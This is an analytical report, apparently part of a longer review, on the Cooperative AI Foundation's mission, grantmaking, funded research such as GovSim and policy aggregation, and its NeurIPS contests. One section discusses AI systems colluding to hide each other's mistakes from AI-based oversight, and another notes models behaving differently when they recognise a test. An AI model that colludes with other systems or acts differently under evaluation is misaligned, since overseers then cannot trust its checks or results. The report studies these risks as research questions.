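In *Cooperative AI*, a personal guide for beginners on the EA Forum, a foundation employee used the same fact to answer the dual-use objection. The employee accepts that these skills are dual-use, but argues that people outside the field are already developing them, so cooperative AI researchers should concentrate on studying them and steering them towards beneficial uses.

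This defence is hard to reconcile with the neglectedness criterion. A grant to build a capability does little harm if companies will build it anyway, but it also does little good. If they will not, the grant could make a real difference, and the foundation would share responsibility for any harm. Both arguments are strongest for research that companies neglect and that adds little to what agents can do, such as measuring their behaviour, finding the causes of conflict and designing safeguards. The foundation moved towards this kind of work in 2025.

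### When cooperation is collusion

AI systems can also cooperate against people. Critch warned that even research on peaceful cooperation might help machines collude and leave humans out, gradually replacing them by cooperating faster and better.

Collusion could also weaken the common safety measure of using one AI system to check another's work, which fails if the two systems cooperate to hide their mistakes. The mathematician and alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy made a related point in reply to Critch: if individual systems have flawed goals, it might be better for them to be bad at coordination. On this view, the value of cooperative AI depends on how well alignment research is going, which the foundation doesn't control.

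The foundation has responded by treating collusion as part of the subject. When a reader of the beginner's guide raised the problem of collusion, the author answered that methods for detecting and preventing it were already a priority in the grant call at the time. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, 2025), the foundation's main report on the subject, lists collusion as one of three basic ways groups of AI systems can fail.

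This answer is reasonable, but it is a significant concession, because the founders gave the foundation the mission of *improving* cooperative intelligence, and detecting collusion means making some kinds of cooperation harder.

### From improving cooperation to controlling it

In its 2024 strategy, the Cooperative AI Foundation described its purpose differently, writing that it and its grantees sought to "understand and control" cooperation in advanced AI. It said it preferred "control" to "encourage" because cooperation between AI systems might sometimes be undesirable.

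The two high-priority areas in the 2025 call put this into practice by separating *capabilities*, what a system can do, from *propensities*, what it tends to do. An agent may be able to deceive others but rarely do so. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* lists examples such as spite, vengefulness, a preference for a particular idea of fairness, and a desire for influence over other agents. Some propensities can either help or harm cooperation. A readiness to punish, for instance, can deter cheating or start a feud.

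The foundation also distinguished cooperativeness from pure altruism. In the epidemic game, a country that always shares loses 0.5 every time it meets a hoarder, and few people would deploy an AI system that others could exploit so easily. The foundation wants agents that reach mutually beneficial outcomes even when exploiters are present. Tit-for-tat is a simple example, because a country that always hoards can exploit it only once.

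In both areas, applicants who study how a capability or propensity arises have to look for general causes, such as a feature of the agent's training, not just show that one model behaved well in one experiment. They may use language models or multi-agent reinforcement learning if they can explain why the results should apply to more advanced agents in complex settings.

In November 2025 Tilli took this argument further and questioned the field's most popular experiment, in which researchers have language models play the Prisoner's Dilemma or a similar game. Such games are much simpler than real life. They probably appear in the models' training data, and models may respond more to a scenario's wording than to its payoffs, or behave differently when they recognise a test. An agent can also "cooperate" merely because it lacks the strategic skill to work out that cheating would bring it a better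 result, which could falsely reassure researchers. This last problem should shrink as agents become better strategists, but the others may not.

Tilli instead proposes testing agents for one property at a time and working out separately how each property affects a group. The article lists 27 properties in five clusters, drawn up with help from participants in the foundation's 2025 retreat. Credibility and coerciveness appear in the same cluster, and Tilli does not say which properties are desirable, because that depends on an agent's other properties and where people use it. The commercial incentives for some properties are so strong that the practical question may be how to limit the damage.

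By spring 2026 the foundation was using the new wording in its mission. Its advertisement for a chief executive describes the mission as ensuring that people can "understand and control the extent to which those AI systems cooperate", and adds the aim of using AI to improve human cooperation. The original mission still appears in the advertisement's opening paragraph, so the foundation seems to have kept it and added to it.

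| Year | How the foundation described its purpose or priorities |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Improve the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI |
| 2024 | Understand and control cooperation, some of which may be undesirable |
| 2025 | Define, measure and explain the capabilities and propensities that affect cooperation |
| 2026 | Understand and control how far AI systems cooperate, and use AI to help people cooperate |

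The concern dates back to the founding paper, which discussed threats, collusion and punishment in 2020, and the foundation took up differential progress in 2022. It has since become more prominent, as a warning about the research became a large part of its purpose. The foundation has also kept the more hopeful side of its mission, and its blog for the summer of 2026 includes posts on AI for democracy and on AI representatives that deliberate for people.

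More awkwardly, the foundation admitted in the advertisement that the meaning of cooperative AI might have to evolve. Dafoe and colleagues had wanted the term to have a precise scope from the beginning. Six years later the foundation was still unsure what that scope was, and the uncertainty had already made its grant programme less efficient.

### How the foundation reviewed applications in 2024

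The foundation launched a new grant process in 2024, to make its reviews faster and more rigorous and to give applicants several chances a year. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025* describes how it worked:

1. Applicants sent in a full proposal by one of four deadlines between January and October.
2. The foundation's technical staff screened and reviewed the proposals. They could not keep up with the number, so the foundation hired outside reviewers as contractors.
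3. From the third round on, a committee of senior outside researchers checked these early decisions and could overrule them. The foundation added this step after feedback from its trustees.
4. External experts reviewed the proposals that remained.
5. The committee recommended which of them to fund.
6. The trustees or the executives, depending on the size of the grant, made the final decision.

When in doubt, reviewers let a proposal through to the next stage. They also wrote detailed comments for many rejected applicants. Both practices were generous to applicants but took up much of senior staff's and volunteer experts' time.

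### Three awards from 350 applications

The Cooperative AI Foundation received just over 350 applications in 2024 and funded three of them, under 1%, for a total of £657,000. At the end of the year, two more applicants were revising proposals worth about £170,000 in total. Funding both would raise the success rate to about 1.4%.

The programme was less competitive than the figure suggests, because a large majority of applications were outside the foundation's scope and many of the rest did not match its priorities. If four in five were out of scope, for example, about 70 would remain, and three awards would give a success rate of around 4%.

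The three awards used less than half of the year's grant budget, so a lack of money did not limit their number. The foundation's total grant spending for 2024 was higher, presumably because it included awards made outside the open call or in earlier years.

None of the three proposals succeeded exactly as submitted. One applicant had revised the proposal, and the foundation attached conditions to the other two. The foundation took this as a sign that the applications contained more good ideas than fundable proposals, and that some applicants might have succeeded with help during the application process.

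The foundation's feedback did not have the intended effect. Several applicants with promising ideas never resubmitted, although the foundation had encouraged them to. Others took any comments as encouragement and sent back proposals that had almost no chance of being funded.

The foundation blamed itself for much of this. It had deliberately described its scope as broadly as possible, and concluded that it had failed to explain what cooperative AI was or which work it wanted most. It also faulted its reliance on outside committee members, who had more pressing jobs and changed from round to round. They therefore could not easily learn from earlier decisions, and nobody was directly accountable for the results.

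### The changes in 2025

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | As inclusive as possible | A list of research areas, two with high priority |
| First submission | Full proposal | Pre-proposal of up to two pages |
| Deadlines | Four | Two planned |
| Reviewers' feedback | After the decision, for many applicants | During the review, for a small number of finalists |
| Final recommendation | Committee of outside researchers | Foundation staff, with advisers able to comment |
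| Early-career track | None | Up to £100,000 for up to 12 months |

The main change was a two-stage process, in which the foundation now invites only the best applicants from the first stage to write a full proposal. These applicants receive reviewers' comments before the foundation decides, and can reply and revise. The early-career track is mainly for people within two or three years of finishing a doctorate, and reviewers also consider how much a grant would help the applicant's career. However, the first award in this track went to an associate professor (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025).

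The foundation also decided to accept a higher risk of rejecting good proposals by mistake, even though it could not find enough of them. It reasoned that it could spend about 40% less effort on the early stages of review, lose very few good projects, and use the time saved to improve the strongest ones. It added that reviewers can easily recognise an exceptional proposal.

The argument about time is sound, because so much work went into hopeless applications in 2024. The claim about exceptional proposals is harder to accept, because the foundation rarely learns what a rejected project would have achieved. A two-page limit may also favour familiar ideas from well-known researchers, who need less space to persuade a reviewer.

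Letting staff make the final recommendation makes it clearer who is responsible for a decision, but it weakens an outside check at a charity that already depends on one funder. The foundation kept some safeguards. Advisers can review both the shortlist and the final recommendations and submit their own views. The foundation's advisers, affiliates and contractors may apply for grants, but external reviewers play a larger part in assessing their applications.

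### What happened in later rounds

The first deadline under the new rules was 18 January 2025. The foundation, which a year earlier had been unable to spend half its budget, then postponed the next deadline to late 2025 or early 2026, citing the "high volume of strong proposals" it had received.

The number of awards also rose, from three in 2024 to about twice that in 2025. In July 2025 the foundation described three grants for projects starting that year and said it had made four more in 2025 that it had not yet published. At least one of the seven, a study of AI agents and international security by a Stockholm peace institute, may have come from outside the open call.

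The two-stage process probably contributed to this, but the clearer scope or growing interest in AI agents might have too. The foundation did not say how many people applied in 2025, so there is no success rate to compare with the previous year's.

The foundation announced no further research call on its blog until June 2026, when it launched the joint fund with Schmidt Sciences and other partners. Schmidt Sciences runs the application process, and the largest grants can reach $1 million, more than the foundation awarded through its whole 2024 call. Applicants have to show that their work would improve scientific understanding or help people "understand, evaluate, or control" the risks that arise when AI systems interact. The published criteria do not include differential progress or any other explicit test for dual-use research. The partners expected to announce their decisions in autumn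 2026.

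## What the grants paid for and what came of them

By July 2025 the foundation had published details of 17 research grants, worth about $3.7 million in total. The results so far include a new method, partly funded by the foundation, for choosing one course of action for people who disagree. They also include a test of whether language models can share a limited resource, though this test almost certainly existed before the grant that now supports it.

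Most of the money pays for people's time. Under the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 rules, a grant can cover research staff, computing, travel and publication, but not teaching. Overheads can add at most 10%.

### The 17 grants

The Cooperative AI Foundation described 12 grants in a list last updated in December 2024 and five more in a list updated in July 2025. The table sorts the grants by research topic.

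| Kind | Recipient | Sum | Years | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Vincent Conitzer, Carnegie Mellon | $500,000 | 2021–25 | What decision and game theory do cooperative machines need? |
| Theory | Joseph Halpern, Cornell | $123,682 | 2023–25 | What is an intention, and can agents share one? |
| Theory | Tobias Gerstenberg and Dorsa Sadigh, Stanford | $500,000 | 2024–25 | How do people judge whether one agent helped another? |
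| Learning agents | Jakob Foerster and Christian Schroeder de Witt, Oxford | £166,370 | 2021–23 | How can agents allow for each other's learning? |
| Learning agents | Dylan Hadfield-Menell, MIT | $134,175 | 2023–24 | How well do agents cooperate with strangers? (a contest) |
| Learning agents | Akbir Khan, University College London | £10,000 | 2023 | Can an agent steer its opponents' learning in complex games? |
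| Learning agents | Wolfram Barfuss, Bonn | €172,000 | 2023–25 | When do learning agents cooperate without being designed to? |
| Learning agents | Matthias Gerstgrasser and David Parkes, Harvard | $140,000 | 2024 | Can a leader's commitment get others to cooperate? |
| Learning agents | Eugene Vinitsky, New York University | $150,974 | 2024–25 | How can an agent adapt quickly to a new team? |
| Language models | Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine, Washington and Berkeley | $450,000 | 2023–25 | How well do language models negotiate and cooperate? |
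| Language models | Mithun Chakraborty and Michael Wellman, Michigan | $347,424 | 2024–26 | How should researchers measure cooperativeness? |
| Language models | Max Kleiman-Weiner, Washington | $293,574 | 2024–26 | How do cooperative norms emerge among selfish agents? |
| Language models | Mia Taylor, Center on Long-Term Risk | £74,344 | 2025–26 | How do models acquire goals such as spite? |
| Language models | Sophia Hatz, Uppsala | SEK 639,830 | 2025–26 | How can researchers measure the ability to coerce? |
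| Helping people | Ariel Procaccia, Harvard | $233,264 | 2024–25 | How can one AI system act for people who disagree? |
| Helping people | Finale Doshi-Velez, Harvard | $213,707 | 2024–27 | Can AI support humanitarian negotiators? |
| Policy | Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) | SEK 373,000 | 2025 | What risks do interacting AI agents pose to international security? |

SIPRI's policy study fits none of the other four kinds. The table leaves out later awards, including four that the Cooperative AI Foundation had made by July 2025 but had not yet described. It posted a newer list in April 2026.

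The three grants from the 2024 open call, which the Cooperative AI Foundation valued at £657,000, appear to have gone to Chakraborty and Wellman, Kleiman-Weiner, and Doshi-Velez. The foundation's 2024 accounts list £276,001 for Michigan, £233,416 for Washington and £169,401 for Harvard, which match those researchers' grants in the table at about $1.26 to the pound. The three sums total £678,818, and a slightly different exchange rate would explain the difference from £657,000. Almost all the rest of that year's grant spending went to PhD fellowships and other support for early-career researchers.

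### The shift towards language models

The next table groups the grants by the year they began and gives amounts in thousands of dollars. It uses round exchange rates of $1.27 to the pound, $1.08 to the euro and 10 Swedish kronor to the dollar, so the rows may not add up exactly.

| First year | Theory | Learning agents | Language models | Helping people | Policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
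| 2021 | 500 | 211 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 711 |
| 2023 | 124 | 333 | 450 | 0 | 0 | 906 |
| 2024 | 500 | 291 | 641 | 447 | 0 | 1,879 |
| 2025 | 0 | 0 | 158 | 0 | 37 | 196 |
| **Total** | **1,124** | **835** | **1,249** | **447** | **37** | **3,692** |

Research on language models received none of the grant money in 2021 and half of it in 2023, all through the grant to Jaques and Levine. It remained the largest category in 2024, when the foundation also began to fund AI that helps people decide and negotiate. The 2025 row includes too few awards to show a trend, because the four undescribed awards could easily add up to more than the three it includes.

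Some grants could also be classed under more than one kind. Chakraborty and Wellman study both language-model agents and reinforcement learners, and moving their grant to "learning agents" would put that kind ahead of language-model agents, by $1.18 million to $0.90 million. Funding would still have shifted toward language-model research, since the foundation funded none in its first round.

The joint fund that the foundation announced with Schmidt Sciences and others in June 2026 could change the mix far more. It is worth up to $10 million, almost three times the total of all 17 grants, though the partners have not said how much of that comes from the foundation. The foundation lists four areas for the fund, none of which is about helping people cooperate: realistic test environments, the behaviour of large networks of agents, the systems that agents use for identity, reputation and commitment,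 and methods of oversight.

### Intention, help and learning to cooperate

Several of the theory grants fund research on questions that people answer without much thought. If one robot moves a box out of another's path, for example, whether it helped depends on whether the other robot would have reached its goal anyway, and on whether the first robot meant to clear the way. Gerstenberg and Sadigh set out to build computer models of such judgments. They simulate what would have happened if the first agent had acted differently and compare the results with human participants' judgments. Halpern looks for a usable definition of intention, including intentions that a group shares, and for ways to reward agents that signal their intentions reliably.

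Barfuss uses large public goods games to study when learning agents start to cooperate without being designed to. These games have a structure similar to that of climate policy. In a game with ten players, for example, each can put a dollar into a pot, which is then tripled and split equally. Each dollar returns only 30 cents to the player who gave it, yet if everyone gives, everyone receives $3. With 100 players, the return on one's own dollar falls to 3 cents, so the temptation to give nothing grows.

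The foundation lists one output for this grant, "Collective Cooperative Intelligence", which it described in December 2024 as forthcoming in the journal *PNAS*. Hammond, the foundation's research director, is a co-author, according to the references in his report on multi-agent risks, so the paper is weaker evidence of what the grant achieved by itself. Barfuss had already published on the dynamics of learning agents by 2022, so the grant extended an existing line of research.

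### Choosing for people who disagree

Procaccia's project has produced the clearest result of any grant on the list. It starts from a simple method for serving several people at once, which is to score each person's satisfaction and choose the *policy* (the rule for what to do in each situation) with the highest total.

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) explains why this can go wrong. An AI system can learn what people want by watching what they do, but their behaviour provides no common scale for comparing one person's wishes with another's. If the system doubles all its numbers for how much one person wants each outcome, its predictions of that person's behaviour stay the same, but that person's wishes count twice as much in the total.

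Voting avoids the problem because a ranking has no scale, but there are too many policies to rank. The paper's test problem has 243 situations with six possible actions in each, which makes about 10^189 policies even if the system never acts at random.

The paper solves this with geometry. It describes each policy by how often it leads to each combination of situation and action, which makes every policy a point inside a many-sided solid. A person's score for a policy is the share of the solid's volume containing policies the person likes no better than that one. A computer can estimate these shares without listing every policy.

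One of their rules, *max-quantile*, picks the policy with the highest minimum score. They prove that some policy always scores at least 37% with everyone, however many people there are. The proof uses the fact that any flat cut through the solid's centre of gravity leaves at least 1/e of the volume, or about 37%, on each side. Each person's preferences define such a cut.

For example, suppose three people each object to a different one of three actions. If the system takes each action a third of the time, each person prefers the result to 44% of all policies. Any other mixture uses the action somebody objects to more often, and that person then prefers the result to fewer than 44% of policies. With more people and actions, the guarantee falls towards 37%.

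The paper then tests its rules on a simulated inspector who can check one of five warehouses at a time. An unchecked warehouse tends to become risky and then have an accident. The simulated people care about different warehouses and use different scales for the damage. In the results below, inequality is 0 when everyone does equally well and higher when they don't. "Overall" is the geometric mean of people's satisfaction, so higher is better.

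| Rule | Inequality, 5 people | Overall, 5 people | Inequality, 10 people | Overall, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up satisfaction | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Favour the worst-off | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Borda count (add up scores) | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

With five people, adding up everyone's satisfaction almost ignored one person. Max-quantile gave the most equal results in both tests, but the Borda count did slightly better overall with ten people.

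The test was bound to favour voting to some extent, because it assigned people different scales at random. If a larger number really meant that someone would suffer more, a rule that ignored the scale would discard useful information. Whether voting is better therefore depends on whether different people's losses can be compared, which economists and philosophers have long disputed.

The method has practical limits too. Alamdari and colleagues say it needs better algorithms to go beyond thousands of people, situations and actions. They prove that some of their other voting rules are hard to compute in the worst case. They also expect that people could sometimes gain by misstating their preferences, though this would be difficult if the system learned those preferences from behaviour. In the experiment, the system already knows everyone's goals, and no real people take part. Under the grant's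 plan, the system would learn preferences from behaviour and people would assess the results.

The paper has the same title as the grant, appeared during the grant period, and acknowledges partial support from the foundation. It also credits Canadian and American public funders, so the foundation can claim part of the credit for the work.

### Can language models share a lake?

Kleiman-Weiner's grant pays for research on how self-interested AI agents develop norms of cooperation, especially by talking to each other. Its best-known tool is GovSim, the Governance of the Commons Simulation. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, and Kleiman-Weiner was one of the paper's three joint lead authors.

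In GovSim, five agents, all running on the same language model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch. The simulation then reveals every catch, the agents discuss it, and the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If each agent catches 10 tons from a full lake, 50 remain and the lake refills. If each catches 12, 40 remain and the next month begins with 80. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses permanently. Two other scenarios apply the same arithmetic to sheep on a pasture and factories on a river.

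A run succeeds if the resource lasts 12 months. GPT-4o, the best model, succeeded in 8 of 15 runs, Claude 3 Opus in 7 and GPT-4 Turbo in 6. Eight of the 13 models in the main comparison failed every time, usually within the first two months.

Piatti and colleagues attribute this mostly to poor foresight. Models that did better on a separate test of forming beliefs about other agents also kept the resource going longer, with a correlation of 0.83. Conversation also reduced overuse by 21%. However, the norms agents developed were fragile. When a greedy newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the success rate fell from 53% to 33%.

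A short reminder of what would happen if everyone took too much had a large effect. In an early version of the experiment, Claude 3 Haiku lasted one month without it and the full 12 with it. The authors connect this to *universalization*, a form of moral reasoning in which people ask what would happen if everybody did the same. But the reminder, as quoted in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), also gives the largest sustainable catch. Models that were bad at working out this number may have improved simply because they no longer needed to calculate it.

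The scores also depend heavily on details. The first version of the paper, from April 2024, included only the lake, and GPT-4 kept the fish alive for 12 months in every run. In the final version, from December, the model labelled GPT-4 succeeded in 1 of 15 runs across the three scenarios, so it must have failed in at least four of its five runs at the lake. A different release of GPT-4 or a change in the instructions may explain the drop. Five runs per scenario are too few for a precise ranking, and all the models are now more than two years old.

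GovSim has been more durable as a tool. Its code is public, and the reproducibility study reran it in 2025. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) builds on it to study how agents govern themselves and cites other work on elected leaders, sanctions and reputation among language-model agents.

This is good evidence that GovSim is useful, but the foundation deserves little credit for creating it. The April version does not acknowledge the foundation. The final version acknowledges it along with several other funders, and the foundation's description of the grant lists GovSim as an example of the environments to be developed. The foundation seems to have backed a promising project after its first results, which may be a sensible way to choose grants.

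### Negotiation and the measurement of cooperation

Jaques and Levine received the largest grant for language-model research. They proposed a benchmark for conversations between models and people that would measure negotiation, deception, moral reasoning and the ability to model other agents. The foundation hoped the benchmark would help people defend themselves against deceptive or coercive models and also lead to models that cooperate better.

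*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) covers part of the same topic and thanks the foundation along with ten other funders, including Amazon-backed programmes and the American military research agency DARPA. It does not say which grant supported it, and the foundation was funding two projects at the University of Washington at the time, so it is unclear whether Jaques and Levine's grant helped pay for the paper.

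Chakraborty and Wellman address a problem with all such benchmarks, which is that an agent may care about others and still be bad at helping them. In the epidemic example, a country that always shares means well but does nothing to persuade a hoarder to change. Their project therefore measures outcomes, and credits agents for competence and creativity in making everyone better off. However, an agent's score then depends on its partners. A skilled negotiator with stubborn partners could score below a mediocre one with friendly partners, unless researchers test both with the same range of partners.

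The foundation has also paid for smaller projects on measurement. It says it spent $34,147 on two researchers whom Kleiman-Weiner mentored in a training programme. Jinyeop Song developed a way to measure how much power language-model agents have, and Zora Che studied how accurately models judge what they and other models know.

### How a model might learn spite

Mia Taylor's project at the Center on Long-Term Risk is about *other-regarding goals*, which take account of what other agents want. Examples include altruism and spite (the wish to see others do worse).

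A model could become spiteful without anyone intending it if developers train it on games in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. In these games, a model whose goal is to win points and one whose goal is to take points from its opponent will choose the same moves and earn the same reward, so training cannot distinguish between the two goals.

The difference appears later, in a mixed-motive setting. In the earlier example, a blockade by country A would reduce A's payoff by 0.5 and country B's by 2. An agent that cares only about its own payoff gains nothing by carrying it out, but one that values each point B loses at more than a quarter of a point of its own will go ahead. Spite can therefore make a threat credible even if the agent has no way to commit itself.

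Taylor is investigating what leads a model to adopt one goal or the other. If the text a language model learns from before reinforcement learning contains many examples of behaviour that fits a particular goal, the model may be more likely to adopt that goal when later rewards are compatible with it. Developers could then encourage cooperation by adding examples of it to that text. If the examples make little difference, developers would have to rely on reinforcement learning, for instance by including games in which the model loses points for acting spitefully.

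The project fits the foundation's 2025 priorities well, since the foundation gives spite as an example of a propensity worth studying. The centre that received the grant is less independent of the foundation than most recipients, because it has ties to both the foundation's main funder and Jesse Clifton, a foundation trustee. The grant is under 3% of the published total but large enough to need the trustees' approval under the £50,000 rule.

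### Coercion, diplomacy and humanitarian aid

Hatz works in Uppsala's Department of Peace and Conflict Research and leads a working group on international AI governance at a centre for nuclear disarmament. Her project addresses the dual-use problem of credible commitments. She aims to develop practical measures of coercive capability and model how the risk grows as that capability increases. A usable measure would help the foundation apply its principle of differential progress.

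The SIPRI grant pays for a scoping study (a first survey used to plan further research) of how interactions between AI agents could affect peace and security. The institute wants to draw diplomats' attention to the problem and prepare a possible larger project on how governments could manage it together. A follow-up project or discussion of the subject in diplomatic talks would be a better sign of success than citations.

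Doshi-Velez's project is about negotiations in humanitarian crises, where aid workers may need several parties to agree before they can reach people. Game theorists usually ask which coalition is best, but negotiators also have to build the coalition over several rounds, and the order in which they win over the parties can matter. The project uses multi-agent reinforcement learning to look for good strategies and language models to extract important facts from negotiators' case files.

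The researchers plan to test the system first with ordinary users in invented scenarios and then with teams of frontline negotiators. This is one of the few grants whose results could show directly whether cooperative AI helps people with a real cooperation problem. The grant runs until 2027, later than any other on the list.

### What a list of outputs can show

The foundation lists "selected outputs" for many of its grants, but how closely these outputs are linked to the funding varies a great deal.

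| Work | Link to a grant |
|---|---|
| *Policy Aggregation* | Partly paid for by the grant of the same name |
| "Collective Cooperative Intelligence" | Listed as an output of Barfuss's grant; the foundation's research director is a co-author |
| *Cooperate or Collapse* | First version almost certainly preceded the grant; final version thanks the foundation |
| *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* | Thanks the foundation and ten other funders, without naming a grant |

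Khan's £10,000 grant supported a project that tested and extended methods for steering an opponent's learning. The foundation's summary also mentions a version of Melting Pot, a set of test environments for learning agents, that needs less computing power. This version could be mistaken for a result of the grant, but the foundation describes it as "related but independent work".

A similar problem arises when a paper has several funders. *Coopshift* (2026), a paper by Conitzer and two co-authors on cooperation between language models, acknowledges the foundation, the foundation's own main funder, and a fund belonging to the investor Jaan Tallinn. The other two funders might have paid for the work without the foundation.

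The foundation's 2025 impact report, which covers the years up to the end of 2024, does not assess what would have happened without the research grants. Tilli wrote that the foundation saw "many early indications" of promising work, but the figures in her summary are mostly counts of applicants and participants, sums awarded, and survey answers from people who attended events. In the 2024 accounts, the trustees said they were mainly assessing "short-term execution success rather than long-term impact".

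That was reasonable in early 2025, when many of the projects were still running. It is less reasonable now, because 12 of the 17 grants were listed as ending by the end of 2025. The trustees had said the first impact report would begin a yearly comparison of results with expectations, but the foundation's blog listed no second report by September 2026.

The foundation could learn a good deal by following up the finalists it rejected. If most found other money and did the work anyway, its grants are probably less necessary than it believes. If most gave up, that would support its claim to fund neglected research. A dozen honest answers would be more informative than a longer list of papers, although the foundation makes only a few awards a year and would have too few cases for statistics.

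## Workshops and contests at NeurIPS

Researchers close to the Cooperative AI Foundation held two workshops at NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, in 2020 and 2021. The foundation then helped run two contests there, in 2023 and 2024, for AI agents that had to cooperate with partners they had never met. The contests attracted a wider range of people than the workshops, which mostly drew people who already studied cooperation. But the contest organisers found it hard to score cooperation without rewarding something else.

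### The workshops of 2020 and 2021

Nine people organised the first workshop, according to its NeurIPS listing, *Cooperative AI*. Four of them (Dario Amodei, Allan Dafoe, Gillian Hadfield and Eric Horvitz) became founding trustees of the Cooperative AI Foundation the following year. A new team ran the second workshop, and by then the foundation could help sponsor it. The table draws on the programmes on the foundation's website, including *Cooperative AI Workshops*.

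| | 12 December 2020 | 14 December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers | Thore Graepel, Amodei, Vincent Conitzer, Dafoe, Hadfield, Horvitz, Sarit Kraus, Kate Larson, Yoram Bachrach | Edward Hughes, Natasha Jaques, Jakob Foerster, Kalesha Bullard, Noam Brown |
| Sponsors | DeepMind, Knowledge 4 All Foundation, Partnership on AI | Included the foundation and DeepMind |
| Theme | The skills that cooperation requires | How to give agents reasons to cooperate, and how they can coordinate once they have them |
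| Papers accepted | 26 | 35 |

The 2020 papers covered subjects as different as bidding in bridge, the board game Diplomacy and voting in the Israeli parliament. The computer scientist Peter Stone, one of the invited speakers, talked about agents that must work as a team without a chance to coordinate beforehand. The 2021 organisers gave this problem more room in their programme, and it later became the basis of both contests. The organisers also paired doctoral students in their first three years with senior researchers, who commented on their methods and drafts.

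The number of papers is a better measure of interest than of new research. Authors could publish the same work elsewhere later, and many would probably have written it without the workshop.

The workshops seem to have mattered for the foundation's network. Eight of the 17 research grants it had described by July 2025, worth about two-thirds of the total, went to people who had organised a workshop, spoken at one or co-written a paper for one. The recipients include Ariel Procaccia and Dorsa Sadigh, who both gave invited talks in 2021, and Max Kleiman-Weiner, a co-author of one of the four best papers of 2020. The foundation may have found good researchers through the workshops, or it may simply have been funding well-known people in a small field.

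The founders had planned further conference workshops, but as of April 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Events* page listed none after 2021. The contests replaced the workshops at NeurIPS, and each ended with a session at the conference.

### Why the partners have to be unfamiliar

An agent can look cooperative simply because it is playing with copies of itself. Suppose three programs each play ten rounds of the epidemic game (1 each for sharing, 0 each for hoarding, 1.5 and −0.5 if only one hoards) with three kinds of partner:

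| Program | With a copy of itself | With a constant hoarder | With tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shares | 10 | −5 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 10 | −0.5 | 10 |
| Shares with copies, hoards with everyone else | 10 | 0 | 1.5 |

All three programs score 10 with copies of themselves, so a test that used only copies could not tell them apart. The first program's weakness shows when it plays the hoarder, and the third's shows when it plays tit-for-tat, where it earns 1.5 from a partner that would have given it 10.

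Both contests therefore mixed entrants' *focal* agents with *background* agents supplied by the organisers, who kept many of these secret until the final. In *resident mode*, the focal agents are in the majority and have to keep cooperating when unfamiliar agents join them. In *visitor mode*, they are in the minority and have to adapt to how the other agents behave.

### The Melting Pot contest of 2023

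Melting Pot is a collection of simple two-dimensional video games that DeepMind built to test multi-agent reinforcement learning. Each agent sees only the part of the map around it. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes the four games the organisers chose.

| Game | Players | How it works | The temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 7 | Apples grow only if somebody cleans the river | Eat while others clean |
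| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | The most common colour of berry ripens faster, but players have different favourites | Hold out for one's own colour |
| Territory: Rooms | 9 | Players claim walls for points and can remove each other from the game | Attack a neighbour |
| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena | 8 | Players collect "cooperate" or "defect" tokens, then meet and play the dilemma with them | Collect "defect" |

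Entrants could train on the games as much as they liked, and could also practise on 22 published *scenarios*, each combining a game with a particular group of background agents. The organisers held back another 51. They made background agents by training programs to have particular habits, and sometimes combined these programs with simple rules. One such agent cleans the river only when other players are cleaning. Others cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma until partners have defected against them a set number of times, from one to three, and then always defect.

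The organisers scored each entry by the average reward of its own agents and compared this with earlier results for Melting Pot:

*scenario score = (entry's reward − worst baseline) / (best baseline − worst baseline)*

If the worst baseline earned 20 and the best earned 60, for example, an entry that earned 70 would score 1.25. A score above 1 meant that the entry beat the best baseline. According to AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, the final score was the average of the four game scores, and each game score was the average of its scenarios.

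The $10,000 prize pool was split into prizes of $5,000, $3,000 and $2,000. The organisers also offered up to $50,000 in computing credits and $10,000 in travel grants to make the contest more accessible. DeepMind and the foundation sponsored the contest, and the foundation's support included its grant to MIT.

The Cooperative AI Foundation counts 672 submissions from 117 teams. Trivedi and colleagues count 73 teams that submitted agents in the development phase and 23 that reached the final. Neither source explains the difference between 117 and 73, though failed submissions may account for some of it. Each finalist chose up to three entries. The organisers tested these on all 51 held-out scenarios and ranked each team by its best entry. Eight of the 23 finalists beat the best baseline.

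The final included some partners that entrants' agents had already faced. During a ten-day practice phase, entrants had received scores on 12 of the final's 51 scenarios and could adjust their agents in response, though they never saw those background agents' code.

### A winner that cooperated with itself

The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a separate set of rules for each game instead of training its agents, and improved the rules by watching how they performed.

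In Territory: Rooms, the team's agents begin by turning and firing the wall-claiming beam in a fixed pattern. If a neighbour does not do the same, they treat it as a background agent and attack it when they can reach it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma game, they collect "defect" tokens whenever they see any, and "cooperate" tokens only if no "defect" tokens are in view.

Several other leading teams also tried to get their agents to recognise each other. Rookie's agents did so by the way they coloured walls. Monkey_king's agents lined up by the river in Clean Up, counted their teammates and divided the work. MeltingTeam thought the best strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma was to cooperate with its own agents and defect against the rest, but it could not get its agents to tell the two groups apart, so it trained them to cooperate with everyone.

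These strategies resemble the third program in the table of epidemic scores, which shares only with its copies. They scored well in the contest because only the focal agents' rewards counted. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* page defines cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to "achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare". The ranking measured how well agents achieved their goals, but not how the others fared.

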